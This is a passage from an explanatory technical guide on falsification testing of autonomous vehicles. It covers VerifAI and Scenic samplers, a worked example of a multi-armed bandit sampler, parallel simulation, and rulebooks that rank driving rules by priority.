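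3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty, where perception errors can decide the outcome.
4. Look for pictures from this region that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system on those cases, using the real network.

The first three steps need no images, so the falsifier searches only over speed and distance. These steps also narrow the fourth. The camera matters only beyond 30 m, and the relevant pictures are those from 30 to 60 m. They fill only 15% of the cube, because the pictures' distance scale appears to run from 0 to 200 m, with 40 m corresponding to 0.2.

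For the fourth step, the researchers tested AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the public ImageNet collection, at 1,000 points spread evenly over the cube. They interpolated between the results to get a fast approximation of where the network fails. On 300 further pictures, the approximation disagreed with AlexNet in 8.7% of cases. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road, which suggests that its training set contained too few such pictures. Inception-v3, a newer network, recognised more of the pictures, but its approximation was wrong more often, in 17.3% of cases. One of Inception-v3's errors was surrounded by correct results, so a coarser set of samples would probably have missed it.

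The researchers then ran the full system on misclassified pictures from the region of uncertainty:

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | no collision |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | no collision |

The first three steps had marked these perception errors as potentially dangerous, but half were harmless. Speed and distance do not clearly separate the harmless errors from the dangerous ones, since 24 mph from 35 m was safe and 25 mph from 40 m was not, so the last step has to run the whole loop.

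The shortcut relies on the always-wrong classifier being the worst case. That is plausible for braking, because a system that never sees the car will brake later than one that sometimes sees it. It may not hold for steering. A network whose output flickers between "obstacle" and "clear" could make a car swerve back and forth, even though the car might be safe if either output stayed constant. The method would leave such a case out of the region of uncertainty and never test it. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same decomposition could one day support proofs of safety, but a proof would have to rule out such cases.

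In a second study, the researchers used a small network instead of idealised classifiers. The network, which had reached 95% accuracy on its validation images, looked for cows on the road in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The researchers varied the cow's rotation, its position by up to 4 m to either side, and the amount of red in the picture. They found a cluster of misclassified images, and the car hit the cow in most of the simulations that used such images.

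### Current version and maintenance

The original braking tools were a Matlab toolbox, whereas VerifAI is a Python package under the permissive 3-Clause BSD licence. As of May 2026, the latest release on the Python Package Index was version 2.1.1, which fixed a bug affecting some Scenic programs with more than 10 objects, according to its release notes. Version 2.1.0, from June 2023, added support for Scenic 3. The project's repository contains newer features, which may be unstable.

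VerifAI comes with examples for the driving simulator CARLA, the robotics simulator Webots, the flight simulator X-Plane, and OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. Any other simulator will work if the engineer writes a client for it. VerifAI also includes its own simple car simulator and can use Scenic's built-in one, so a first test needs no commercial software.

Several of VerifAI's original examples depend on old software. Its *Tutorial / Case Studies* lists Webots 2018, a commercial version with a 30-day trial, as the version to install for the cones and intersection scenarios. Newer, open-source versions should work after users regenerate some of the files. The Gym examples, including cart-pole, depend on a library that does not support TensorFlow 2, the machine-learning framework that other examples need, and the maintainers invite users to contribute an update.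 The emergency-braking example is a better starting point for new users. It runs a Scenic program in Scenic's own simulator and prints separate tables of counterexamples and safe runs.

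## How the search for failures picks the next test

*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single simulation can take a minute or more. At that rate, an afternoon's search may run only a few hundred tests, and the failures it finds depend on how the sampler chooses them. VerifAI's documentation lists two passive samplers, random and Halton, which choose each test without using earlier results. It also lists three active samplers that use those results: cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. Viswanadha and colleagues added a multi-armed bandit sampler.

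The examples below vary two features in the badly parked car scenario. The ego's speed ranges from 5 to 15 m/s, and the gap at which the parked car pulls out ranges from 10 to 20 m.

### Random and Halton sampling

Uniform random sampling draws every value independently, so the engineer can work out how many tests she needs. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 1%, that is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300.

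Random points also bunch together and leave gaps. If the speed range is divided into four equal parts, eight random tests will leave at least one part untested about 38% of the time.

The Halton sequence avoids such gaps by filling each range in a fixed order. Lecture notes from SDU, the University of Southern Denmark, build it from one-dimensional sequences that divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ever finer parts, with a different base for each feature. To get the sixth point in base 2, write 6 in binary as 110, reverse the digits and put them behind the point. The result, 0.011 in binary, is 3/8. With base 2 for the speed and base 3 for the gap, the first eight tests are:

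| Test | Base 2 | Base 3 | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 7/9 | 11.3 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 5/9 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 1/16 | 8/9 | 5.6 | 18.9 |

Each quarter of the speed range gets two tests. The engineer can stop at any point and still have an even spread, which a half-finished grid would not give her.

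The evenness gets worse as the number of features grows, because each feature needs its own base, usually the next prime number. The four-car example in the previous section had 13 features, so the last two would use bases 37 and 41. Their first 36 points are (1/37, 1/41), (2/37, 2/41) and so on. These points lie on a straight line, so none of the first 36 tests combines a high value of one feature with a low value of the other. Scrambling the digits reduces this problem.

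### Simulated annealing, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation

Simulated annealing starts from one test and changes it slightly. The search continues from the new test if its score is lower, and sometimes even if its score is higher, so that it doesn't get stuck early near a test that almost fails. The probability of accepting a higher score shrinks over time. Dreossi and colleagues classified this sampler as passive in 2019, but the current documentation calls it active, which fits because the scores affect which test the search tries next.

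The cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each feature into buckets and gives each bucket a probability. To choose a test, it draws one bucket per feature and then a value uniformly within that bucket. When a run fails, the sampler raises the probability of the buckets that the run's values came from. The ideal sampling distribution would be the distribution of the failures, and cross-entropy measures how far the current distribution is from that ideal.

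If speed is divided into five buckets, each starts with a probability of 0.2. One possible update multiplies every probability by 0.9 after a failure, then adds 0.1 to the bucket where the failure occurred. One failure at 14 m/s, in the top bucket, raises that bucket to 0.28 and lowers the others to 0.18. After ten failures in the top bucket its probability is 0.72, and after twenty it is 0.90. Each of the other buckets then gets about one test in 40. If the system also fails at 6 m/s for a different reason, the search will probably miss it.

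Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score, often a Gaussian process, and updates it after every run. For any untried test, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near tests already run and large far from them. A common rule is to run next the test with the lowest predicted score minus twice the uncertainty.

For example, suppose a run at 14 m/s with a gap of 11 m had a robustness value of 0.8. A similar test might have a predicted robustness of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and subtracting twice the uncertainty gives 0.2. A test in an unexplored part of the space might have a prediction of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5, which gives −1.0. The sampler runs the test in the unexplored part because −1.0 is lower. If its robustness turns out to be 2.5, the uncertainty around it shrinks and the search returns to the area near the original run.

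This method uses how close a run came to failing, whereas the cross-entropy sampler in VerifAI ignores positive scores by default. A run that stayed safe by 10 cm therefore doesn't affect which tests the sampler picks later, and until the first failure it samples as if at random.

### The multi-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a gambling machine with several levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The player wants to find the best lever without wasting too many coins on the others. Viswanadha and colleagues treat each bucket as a lever and each counterexample as a payout. The score of bucket *j* is

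*Q*<sub>j</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + √(2 ln *t* / *T*<sub>j</sub>)

where μ<sub>j</sub> is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, *T*<sub>j</sub> is the number of tests in it and *t* is the number of tests so far. The sampler picks the bucket with the highest score and draws a value uniformly inside it. The first term favours buckets that have produced failures, and the second favours buckets that have had few tests.

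At *t* = 100, consider one bucket with 10 failures in 50 visits and another with no failures in 5 visits.

- First bucket: 0.20 + √(9.21 / 50) = 0.20 + 0.43 = 0.63
- Second bucket: 0 + √(9.21 / 5) = 0 + 1.36 = 1.36

The sampler tries the second bucket, although no test from it has failed. If the choice were only between these two and the second kept passing, the sampler would give it about 19 more tests before going back to the first. Because ln *t* keeps growing, the score of a bucket that is not being tested slowly rises, so the sampler never abandons any bucket.

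The paper has two inconsistencies that matter when implementing the sampler. The text says the algorithm picks the bucket that "minimizes" *Q*, but the listed steps take the maximum. The maximum must be right, since a minimum would steer the search away from failures and from untested buckets. The text also defines μ as a proportion, but the steps add up the failures without dividing by the visits. With raw counts, the first bucket in the example would score 10.43, and the exploration term would hardly matter.

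The sampler first tests every bucket once, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero, and it breaks ties at random. Until the first failure, every μ is zero and the bucket with the fewest visits scores highest, so the sampler visits the buckets evenly. Like cross-entropy, it uses only whether a run failed. It can also search for runs that violate several objectives at once, which the next section covers.

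### Failures that need two features together

Both bucket methods keep a separate tally for each feature, and some failures don't show up in separate tallies. Imagine that the ego and another car approach a junction from different roads, at equal distances. They meet in the middle only if they arrive together, which happens when both are slow or both are fast. Here are 100 invented tests, spread evenly:

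| | Other car slow | Other car fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego slow | 10 failures in 25 | 0 in 25 | 10 in 50 |
| Ego fast | 0 in 25 | 10 in 25 | 10 in 50 |
| Total | 10 in 50 | 10 in 50 | 20 in 100 |

Half of the combinations fail 40% of the time and the other half never fail, but a sampler that uses only the totals gets a failure rate of 20% in every bucket. The bandit gives all four the same score, 0.63, so it does not favor any of them.

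In practice, chance soon upsets the balance. Suppose the cross-entropy sampler finds its first few failures with both cars slow, and raises the probability of a slow ego car to 0.7. Tests with the other car slow then fail 0.7 × 40% = 28% of the time, and tests with it fast fail 12% of the time, so the sampler also raises the probability that the other car is slow. It ends up with many failures at low speed and hardly any tests of two fast cars, where a collision would do more harm.

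Tallying every combination would solve this for two features but not for many. Thirteen features with five buckets each need 65 tallies if each feature is counted separately, but 1.2 billion if every combination is counted. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest, as future work, analysing the covariance of features to find which ones to search together. Bayesian optimisation models all features jointly and can represent such a pattern, but it needs more tests as the number of features grows.

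For an engineer who suspects the connection, an easier remedy is to choose different features. If the program samples the ego's speed and the difference between the two speeds, all the failures fall into the buckets where the difference is close to zero, and either bucket method will find them.

### External parameters in Scenic

An ordinary Scenic program fixes how often each value occurs, whereas an active sampler changes those frequencies as it goes along. Scenic reconciles the two with external parameters, values that a sampler outside Scenic chooses. In the program for the badly parked car, the engineer replaces `Range(10, 20)` with `VerifaiRange(10, 20)`:

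```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'

new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior PullOut(VerifaiRange(10, 20))
```

VerifAI now chooses the gap by cross-entropy. Without the first line it would use Halton, which would still cover the range evenly. The parking angle and the car's colour keep their ordinary distributions. `VerifaiDiscreteRange` does the same for whole numbers and `VerifaiOptions` for lists of choices. The engineer can also start cross-entropy from a guess instead of equal buckets, as in `VerifaiParameter.withPrior(Normal(10, 3))`.

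On each attempt at a scene, Scenic first gets values from the external sampler, then draws everything else and checks the requirements. A rejected scene never reaches the simulator, so it has no score for an active sampler to use. By default, Scenic gives it a score of 1. Cross-entropy ignores positive scores, so rejected scenes don't affect its sampling. For other active samplers, according to comments in the source code, the user should set a suitable value by hand, which is easy to overlook. If the score is a robustness value in metres, 1 looks like a near miss, and Bayesian optimisation could then concentrate its tests around scenes that the program doesn't allow.

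A program with external parameters does not define a complete distribution by itself, so the share of an active sampler's tests that fail is not the system's probability of failure. Suppose the system fails only when the gap is between 10 and 12 m, and then in 10% of runs. If gaps are sampled evenly and a fifth of them fall in that range, 2% of runs fail. When cross-entropy sampling puts 90% of its tests in that range, 9% fail, although the system has not changed.

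The engineer can recover the 2% if she records the probability of the chosen bucket at each draw. She then weights each failure by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and 9% × 0.22 gives 2%. She cannot do this with the bandit, because it picks its bucket by a rule instead of drawing it with a known probability.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) searched driving scenarios with speeds, braking force and safety distance as external parameters, and fed each result back to the sampler. Between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs violated at least one driving rule, depending on the driving system and the type of scenario. These rates don't show how often either system would break a rule in traffic. They also leave a guided search little room to improve, because most tests produce a failure however they are chosen.

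### Running simulations in parallel

Viswanadha and colleagues also let VerifAI run several copies of the simulator at once, using the Python library Ray, and collect the results in one error table. They tested the change in CARLA on seven scenarios based on the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) list of typical pre-crash situations. Each search lasted 30 minutes, and each simulation covered at most about 30 simulated seconds. The parallel version ran five simulations at once.

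| Scenario | Speed-up | Width of confidence interval, parallel ÷ serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Oncoming car turns left across the ego's path | 3.96 | 0.51 |
| 2. Ego turns left across an oncoming car's path | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| 3. Ego overtakes and returns to its lane | 3.87 | 0.48 |
| 4. Another car overtakes the ego | 4.27 | 0.53 |
| 5. Ego overtakes, but the other car speeds up | 2.73 | 0.61 |
| 6. Pedestrian steps out in front of the ego | 3.26 | 0.56 |
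| 7. Pedestrian steps out, and two cars must stop | 5.04 | 0.44 |

The speed-up is the number of simulations in the parallel search divided by the number in the serial search, averaged over the Halton and cross-entropy samplers. It varies partly because simulations end early in some scenarios. Early endings may also explain why the speed-up for scenario 7 was slightly above five, the most that five identical processes should achieve.

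The last column refers to a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a random scenario is unsafe. Viswanadha and colleagues computed it only for Halton, as an approximation to random sampling. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so four times as many tests halve it. Halving the width makes the estimate more precise but doesn't mean that the search reached twice as many kinds of situation, although they liken it to covering twice as much of the search space.

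Parallel runs also delay the feedback. If five simulations run at once and one finishes, an active sampler has to choose the next test before it has the results of the other four. This delay matters little in a search of hundreds of tests, but more in a search of thirty.

In the same experiment, cross-entropy found the most counterexamples, the bandit slightly fewer, and Halton the fewest. The samplers ranked differently for diversity in plots of the sampled points. Viswanadha and colleagues concluded from the plots that the bandit balanced number and diversity in a way the other two did not. They judged diversity by eye and give no numerical measure of it.

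The counts also depend on a loose specification. The monitor required the centres of the ego and the other vehicles to stay at least 5 m apart, on the grounds that a violation roughly corresponds to a collision or a near miss. In three of the seven scenarios, one car overtakes or tries to overtake another. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, a car passing normally in the next lane comes within about 3.5 m and is recorded as a counterexample. Some of the failures in those scenarios may therefore be ordinary overtaking.

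*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) uses evolutionary search, like the genetic algorithm Babikian and colleagues used to look for valid scenes. Evolutionary search suits parallel simulation because each round evaluates a whole population of scenarios. Cheng, Briand and Zhou found that throughput in CARLA grew almost linearly with the number of parallel simulators. Their platform describes scenarios by low-level values such as waypoints and start times, in a format called OpenScenario that is separate from ASAM's OpenSCENARIO standard.

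### Does guided search beat random sampling?

The evidence from driving simulators is mixed, and more limited than the number of published methods suggests. One reason, according to *Drivora*, is that other groups struggle to reuse the search methods, because researchers built them on different simulators and scenario formats. Some were built on LGSVL, which its developer has discontinued. The Drivora platform now includes five testing methods and 12 driving systems, but Cheng and colleagues still list a systematic comparison as future work.

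Several developers of guided methods report that their methods beat random testing. For instance, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) summarises results in which PAFOT, which searches for further violations close to high-risk cases, outperformed both random testing and an earlier guided method, AV-Fuzzer, in CARLA.

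*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) replicated a study in which reinforcement learning combined with a search over many objectives had beaten random testing, but did not confirm the advantage. After the replicators redesigned the learning agent to fit the problem better, it beat random testing in both effectiveness and efficiency. Whether guidance helps can thus depend on design details that a summary of the method would leave out.

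Comparisons between guided methods show differences at least as large. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, used Scenic and VerifAI to test adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Four cars drove in a line on a simulated motorway. The first was an attacker that tried to make the cars behind it crash into each other without being hit itself. With 100 simulations per setting, they counted the successful attacks found by two of VerifAI's samplers:

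| Attacker's manoeuvre | Bayesian optimisation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, three adjustable numbers | 246 | 185 |
| Fixed pattern, six adjustable numbers | 178 | 169 |
| Free choice every six seconds, starting from rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| Free choice every six seconds, starting at steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested the free manoeuvres over a wider range of distances and speeds, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. They think 100 simulations are too few for cross-entropy to find the best solution, particularly when it has more variables to set. That fits the last two rows, but the gap was smaller with six adjustable numbers than with three, so the number of variables can't be the whole explanation. The study includes no random baseline, so cross-entropy may have done no better than chance.

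Many of the 1,594 successes were also variations of one manoeuvre. In the setting with the most successes from rest, they fell into two clusters that both began with full brake, switched to full throttle after about six seconds, and returned to full brake after about twelve. Fixing one such weakness may remove hundreds of counterexamples, so a raw count is a poor measure of how many distinct problems a search has found.

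The choice of method can also depend on whether the goal is to find varied failures or severe ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two learning agents that change the traffic during a simulation instead of fixing all the features beforehand. Both were used to test an end-to-end driving system on six roads in CARLA. The agent that kept its objectives separate produced more violations and a wider range of them, while the one that averaged the objectives into a single reward produced more severe violations. In many cases the two were about equally effective.

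Tests of other software suggest that a search finds fewer failures when it also rewards diversity. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), which includes in-car assistants, found significantly more failures with guided search than with random or combinatorial testing in most of 18 configurations. In one comparison, plain guided search found 196 failures on average, while two versions that also rewarded diversity found 143 and 147.

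How much guidance can help depends first on how rare failures are. If one run in five fails, random sampling finds the first failure after five runs on average, so an active sampler can save very few runs. If one run in 10,000 fails, random sampling will probably find no failures in a few hundred tests. Cross-entropy and the bandit do no better, because they learn only from failures and will probably not find any either. Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search can still make progress if the score falls gradually as a run gets closer to failing.

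An engineer can check this on her own system with little extra work, since Halton is already the default for external parameters. She runs Halton and the active sampler for the same number of simulations, repeats both searches with different random seeds, and compares how many kinds of failure each finds. Halton also needs a different starting point for each repeat, because otherwise it returns the same tests every time.

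## Testing against several objectives with priorities

Sometimes a car cannot satisfy every requirement, and a search that judges each run by a single score handles these situations badly. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car in Austin, Texas. When a scooter rider in the bike lane fell onto the road in front of it, the car broke the lane-keeping rule to avoid the rider, swerving into the lane on its left and nearly crossing into oncoming traffic.

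If the specification joins the two requirements with "and", its robustness value is the smaller of the two margins. A run in which the car swerves 1.2 m over the line scores −1.2. A run in which the car stays in its lane and hits the rider, when it should have kept 0.5 m away, scores −0.5. A falsifier that searches for the lowest value would report the swerve as the worse failure.

The driving benchmarks CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM combine their objectives in a weighted sum, which has a similar problem. Unless each penalty has an upper limit, enough jerky braking can outweigh a collision.

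### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues state the priorities directly in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They developed the method for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, an Aptiv company. Each of their rules is a function that gives a trajectory a number. Zero means full compliance and larger numbers mean worse violations, whereas a larger robustness value is better.

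For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time a car spends above the limit, because a rule that scored 1 for any speeding would give a car that had to speed for a moment no reason to slow down again. A rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. The system doesn't forbid any trajectory outright, because sometimes every available one is bad and the car must still pick one.

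A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *x* violates some higher-priority rule less than *y* does.

A small rulebook for the fallen rider gives "no collision" the highest priority. "Keep to the lane" and "pass the rider with 1 m to spare" rank below it, with no ranking between them. A 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

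| Trajectory | No collision | Lane | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on and hit the rider | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swerve into the next lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Swerving is better than driving on because it violates the collision rule less, and that rule has priority over the lane rule, which swerving violates more. Squeezing past is also better than driving on, because it violates the collision rule less and no other rule more. Squeezing past and swerving are incomparable, because they tie on the collision rule and each violates one lower-priority rule that the other keeps. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps in the ordering useful, because they leave details to the car's designers. If the designers later rank clearance above lane keeping, swerving becomes the best choice, and the opposite ranking favours squeezing past.

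Censi and colleagues prove that three ways of extending a rulebook never reverse a preference it already contains. A designer can add a priority between two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook for manufacturers to extend. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, compared with about 15 in nuTonomy's production code.

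Changing one priority can change which vehicle a car hits. In an experiment, nuTonomy's planner was driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving towards it at 1 m/s. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² and needed almost 13 m to stop, so a collision was certain. With a rulebook that treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault a higher priority than avoiding those caused by others. With this change, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic, at a higher speed but without being at fault.

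### Searching for the worst violations

Viswanadha and colleagues added rulebooks to VerifAI in 2021. Their multi-objective sampler extends the bandit from the previous section, which scores each bucket of a feature's range by its failures and visits. With several rules, the sampler also needs a way to choose which failures count toward a bucket's score.

It reduces each run to a Boolean vector with one entry per rule, which records whether the run broke that rule. It keeps a list of maximal counterexamples, the vectors that no other vector found so far exceeds under the rulebook. Each vector on the list has a table that counts how often each bucket produced it. The search then runs as follows:

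1. Choose a value for each feature as the single-objective bandit does, but add up each bucket's failures over all the tables.
2. Run the simulation and compute its Boolean vector.
3. If the vector is new and no vector on the list is worse, add it with a table of zeros.
4. Delete every vector on the list that the new one exceeds, along with its table.
5. If the run's vector is on the list, add one to its table for each bucket that the run used.

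The published steps omit the condition in step 5, but a vector that isn't on the list has no table to update. Here are five invented runs with the fallen-rider rulebook:

| Run | Rules broken | List after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lane | {lane} |
| 2 | clearance | {lane}, {clearance} |
| 3 | lane, clearance | {lane, clearance} |
| 4 | collision, clearance | {collision, clearance} |
| 5 | lane, clearance | {collision, clearance} |

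After run 2, the list holds two vectors because the rulebook ranks neither above the other. Run 5 earns no credit, although the same result earned credit in run 3.

Viswanadha and colleagues tested the sampler on a crossroads. The ego and five other vehicles started at random positions, drove towards the junction and went straight or turned. Each of the five objectives required the ego's centre to stay at least 5 m from one of the other vehicles. The table gives the number of objectives that the search falsified.

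| Priorities among the five objectives | One simulation at a time | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| All five in a single line | 4 | 5 |
| A graph that ranks some pairs | 4 | 5 |

The five objectives are equally serious, so the priorities only guide the search and don't reflect how serious each violation is. Without priorities, one vector exceeds another only if it violates every objective the other does and at least one more. The list can then hold up to ten vectors at once, for example one for each pair of objectives, and each vector draws the search towards its own buckets. When all five objectives are ranked in a single order, the list never holds more than one vector, which may explain the better result.

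Viswanadha and colleagues also merged the five objectives into one, which a run violated only by coming too close to all five vehicles. The cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample, which is unsurprising because it had no failures to learn from. The comparison changes both the sampler and the objective, so it cannot separate their effects. They also report only one count for each setting, and a difference of one objective could be due to chance.

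### The error value

The 2021 sampler forgets useful results. Suppose a rulebook ranks five rules in a line and a run breaks the lower four. If a later run breaks only the top rule, the sampler deletes everything it learned about the other four and has to rediscover how to break them. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, therefore replaced the list with a number. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, such as cars and robots.)

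The error weight of a rule is 2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of rules with lower priority. The error value of a run is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In one example, rule 4 ranks highest, rules 3 and 2 are equal, and rule 1 ranks lowest, so their weights are 8, 2, 2 and 1. A run that breaks rules 4, 2 and 1 has an error value of 11. Dividing by the largest possible value, 13, gives a normalised error value of 0.85.

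Breaking one rule always adds more than breaking all the rules below it together. Line up the *m* lower rules so that each comes after every rule it outranks. The first has no rules below it and a weight of 1, the second has at most one rule below it and a weight of at most 2, and so on. Together they weigh at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>*m*−1</sup> = 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1

which is one less than the weight of the rule above them. With five rules in a line, the lower four add up to 15 and the top rule counts 16.

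The error value also ranks runs that the rulebook leaves unranked. In the fallen-rider rulebook, the weights are 4, 1 and 1, so swerving and squeezing past tie at 1. Suppose we add a minor rule about staying near the middle of the lane, ranked below lane keeping and unranked against clearance. The weight of lane keeping rises to 2, and the swerve, which breaks both lane rules, scores 3 against 1 for squeezing past, although the rulebook still doesn't rank the two. In a search, this only shifts effort from one kind of failure to another. In a comparison of driving systems, it penalizes swerving more than squeezing past, although nobody chose that priority.

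The error value also ignores how severe each violation is. Suppose one run hits the rider at 10 m/s without leaving the lane, and another leaves the lane and hits the rider at 2 m/s. If the collision rule measures impact severity, the first run is worse under the rulebook. Both runs break the collision and clearance rules, but the second also breaks the lane rule, so the first has an error value of 5 and the second has 6. Chang, Xu and colleagues state that a run which falsifies more under the rulebook always has the higher error value. That is true when each rule is either kept or broken, but this example shows that it can fail when violations have degrees. They acknowledge that the value ignores degrees, and for one scenario they also report average violation scores.

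### Priorities that change during a run

A fixed priority order can also be wrong for part of a drive. Chang, Xu and colleagues give the example of a stalled car blocking the lane. While the ego vehicle is far from the stalled car, staying on its side of the centre line should take priority, since it might otherwise cross too early. Once it is close, avoiding the stalled car should come first. After it has passed, the avoidance rule can be dropped. A dynamic rulebook represents these changes as a sequence of ordinary rulebooks, each covering one segment of the run.

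Their falsifier cuts each trajectory into these segments and scores each segment with its own rulebook. Each segment also has its own sampler, which tracks each bucket's average normalised error value and adds a bonus for buckets with few visits. A run that breaks four minor rules therefore still contributes to its bucket's average after a worse run is found. As published, the sampler increases the visit counter by the maximum error value instead of by 1, so the bonus shrinks as the rulebook gets longer. A second version, for rulebooks that the software builds during the run, avoids this by counting each visit as 1.

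Chang, Xu and colleagues compared the new sampler with the 2021 bandit and with Halton sampling. They tested ten segments from four scenarios, using 900 runs per segment for driving and 600 for a household robot. For the stalled car, the share of runs that broke at least one rule was:

| Segment | New sampler | 2021 bandit | Halton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 31.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% |
| Passing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
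| After passing | 57.1% | 75.3% | 29.9% |

The new sampler had a higher average error value than the bandit in eight of the ten segments, and a higher one than Halton in nine. But the highest error value was the same for all three samplers in every segment, so Halton found a combination of violations as bad as the worst that the guided samplers found, though less often.

The middle row also shows that a counterexample to a rulebook is not necessarily a driving mistake. The ego cannot both stay in its lane and keep clear of a car blocking that lane, so even a perfect driver would break a rule there.

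### ScenicRules

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues published the ScenicRules benchmark in February 2026. It combines a larger rulebook with a library of Scenic programs. Its 19 rules come from earlier research. Two forbid collisions, one with vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians and cyclists) and one with vehicles. Two require the car to stay on the drivable area and on the correct side of the road. Three require it to slow down in time, and five set minimum clearances. The others cover the speed limit, lane keeping, lane centring, reaching the destination, and three measures of comfort.

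Each rule is a Python function that returns a violation score. For collisions the score is based on kinetic energy, and for clearance it is the largest shortfall during the run. The rulebook compares two trajectories using these scores, but the error value depends only on whether each rule was broken.

Nineteen rules allow more than 10<sup>35</sup> priority orders, far too many to choose from by hand. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues therefore sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups. Their baseline order, from the highest priority down, is:

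| Group | Purpose of its rules |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | protect road users from direct harm |
| Road compliance | keep the car where the road layout allows it |
| Safety-enhancing | make traffic safer and smoother, without an immediate danger if broken |
| Social interpretability | make the car predictable to others |
| Precautionary | reduce risks that may arise later |
| Progress, passenger comfort | reach the destination smoothly |

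Users can change the priority order to suit the situation. They might rank progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, so that it can drive against traffic, or give the precautionary group higher priority for a car with weak brakes. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, apparently for its passengers' comfort, which would be the wrong choice under the baseline order.

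### Agreement with human judgement

To test whether this order matches human preferences, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues used the dataset *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021). It contains 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories, which several annotators compared in pairs. For one pair, eight annotators preferred the first trajectory and two preferred the second. The Bradley–Terry statistical model assigns each trajectory a strength to best fit all these votes, and the stronger trajectory in a pair counts as the human preference.

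The rulebook, which was not fitted to this dataset, chose the same trajectory as the annotators for 80.9% of pairs. An earlier hand-made rulebook, combined with a decision tree, reached 78.4%. Two models trained on the data, logistic regression and a random forest, reached 79.1% and 82.3%. These differences are small, since results varied by about two to three percentage points between splits of the data. The median annotator agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, which suggests that no rulebook could get close to 100%.

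Small changes to a rule's definition affected the results. When the "correct side" rule checked only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs, and agreement fell by 2 points. Adjusting thresholds such as the minimum clearance raised agreement to 81.8%.

Choosing the best group order separately for each scenario raised agreement with the annotators' votes to 86.0%. With the safety-critical group fixed at the top, the other four groups can be arranged in 24 ways. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues describe no held-out pairs for this test, so part of the gain may come from fitting each order to the votes used to score it. One case still points to a gap in the rules, which measure the car's distance from pedestrians but don't account for who reduced it. Several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the baseline rulebook ranked changing lanes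 to give them more room above holding course. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians were the ones who had closed the distance.

These comparisons test which of two trajectories is better, but not whether a slight violation should count as a failure, which is what matters when the same rules are used to count counterexamples.

### Choosing the scenarios

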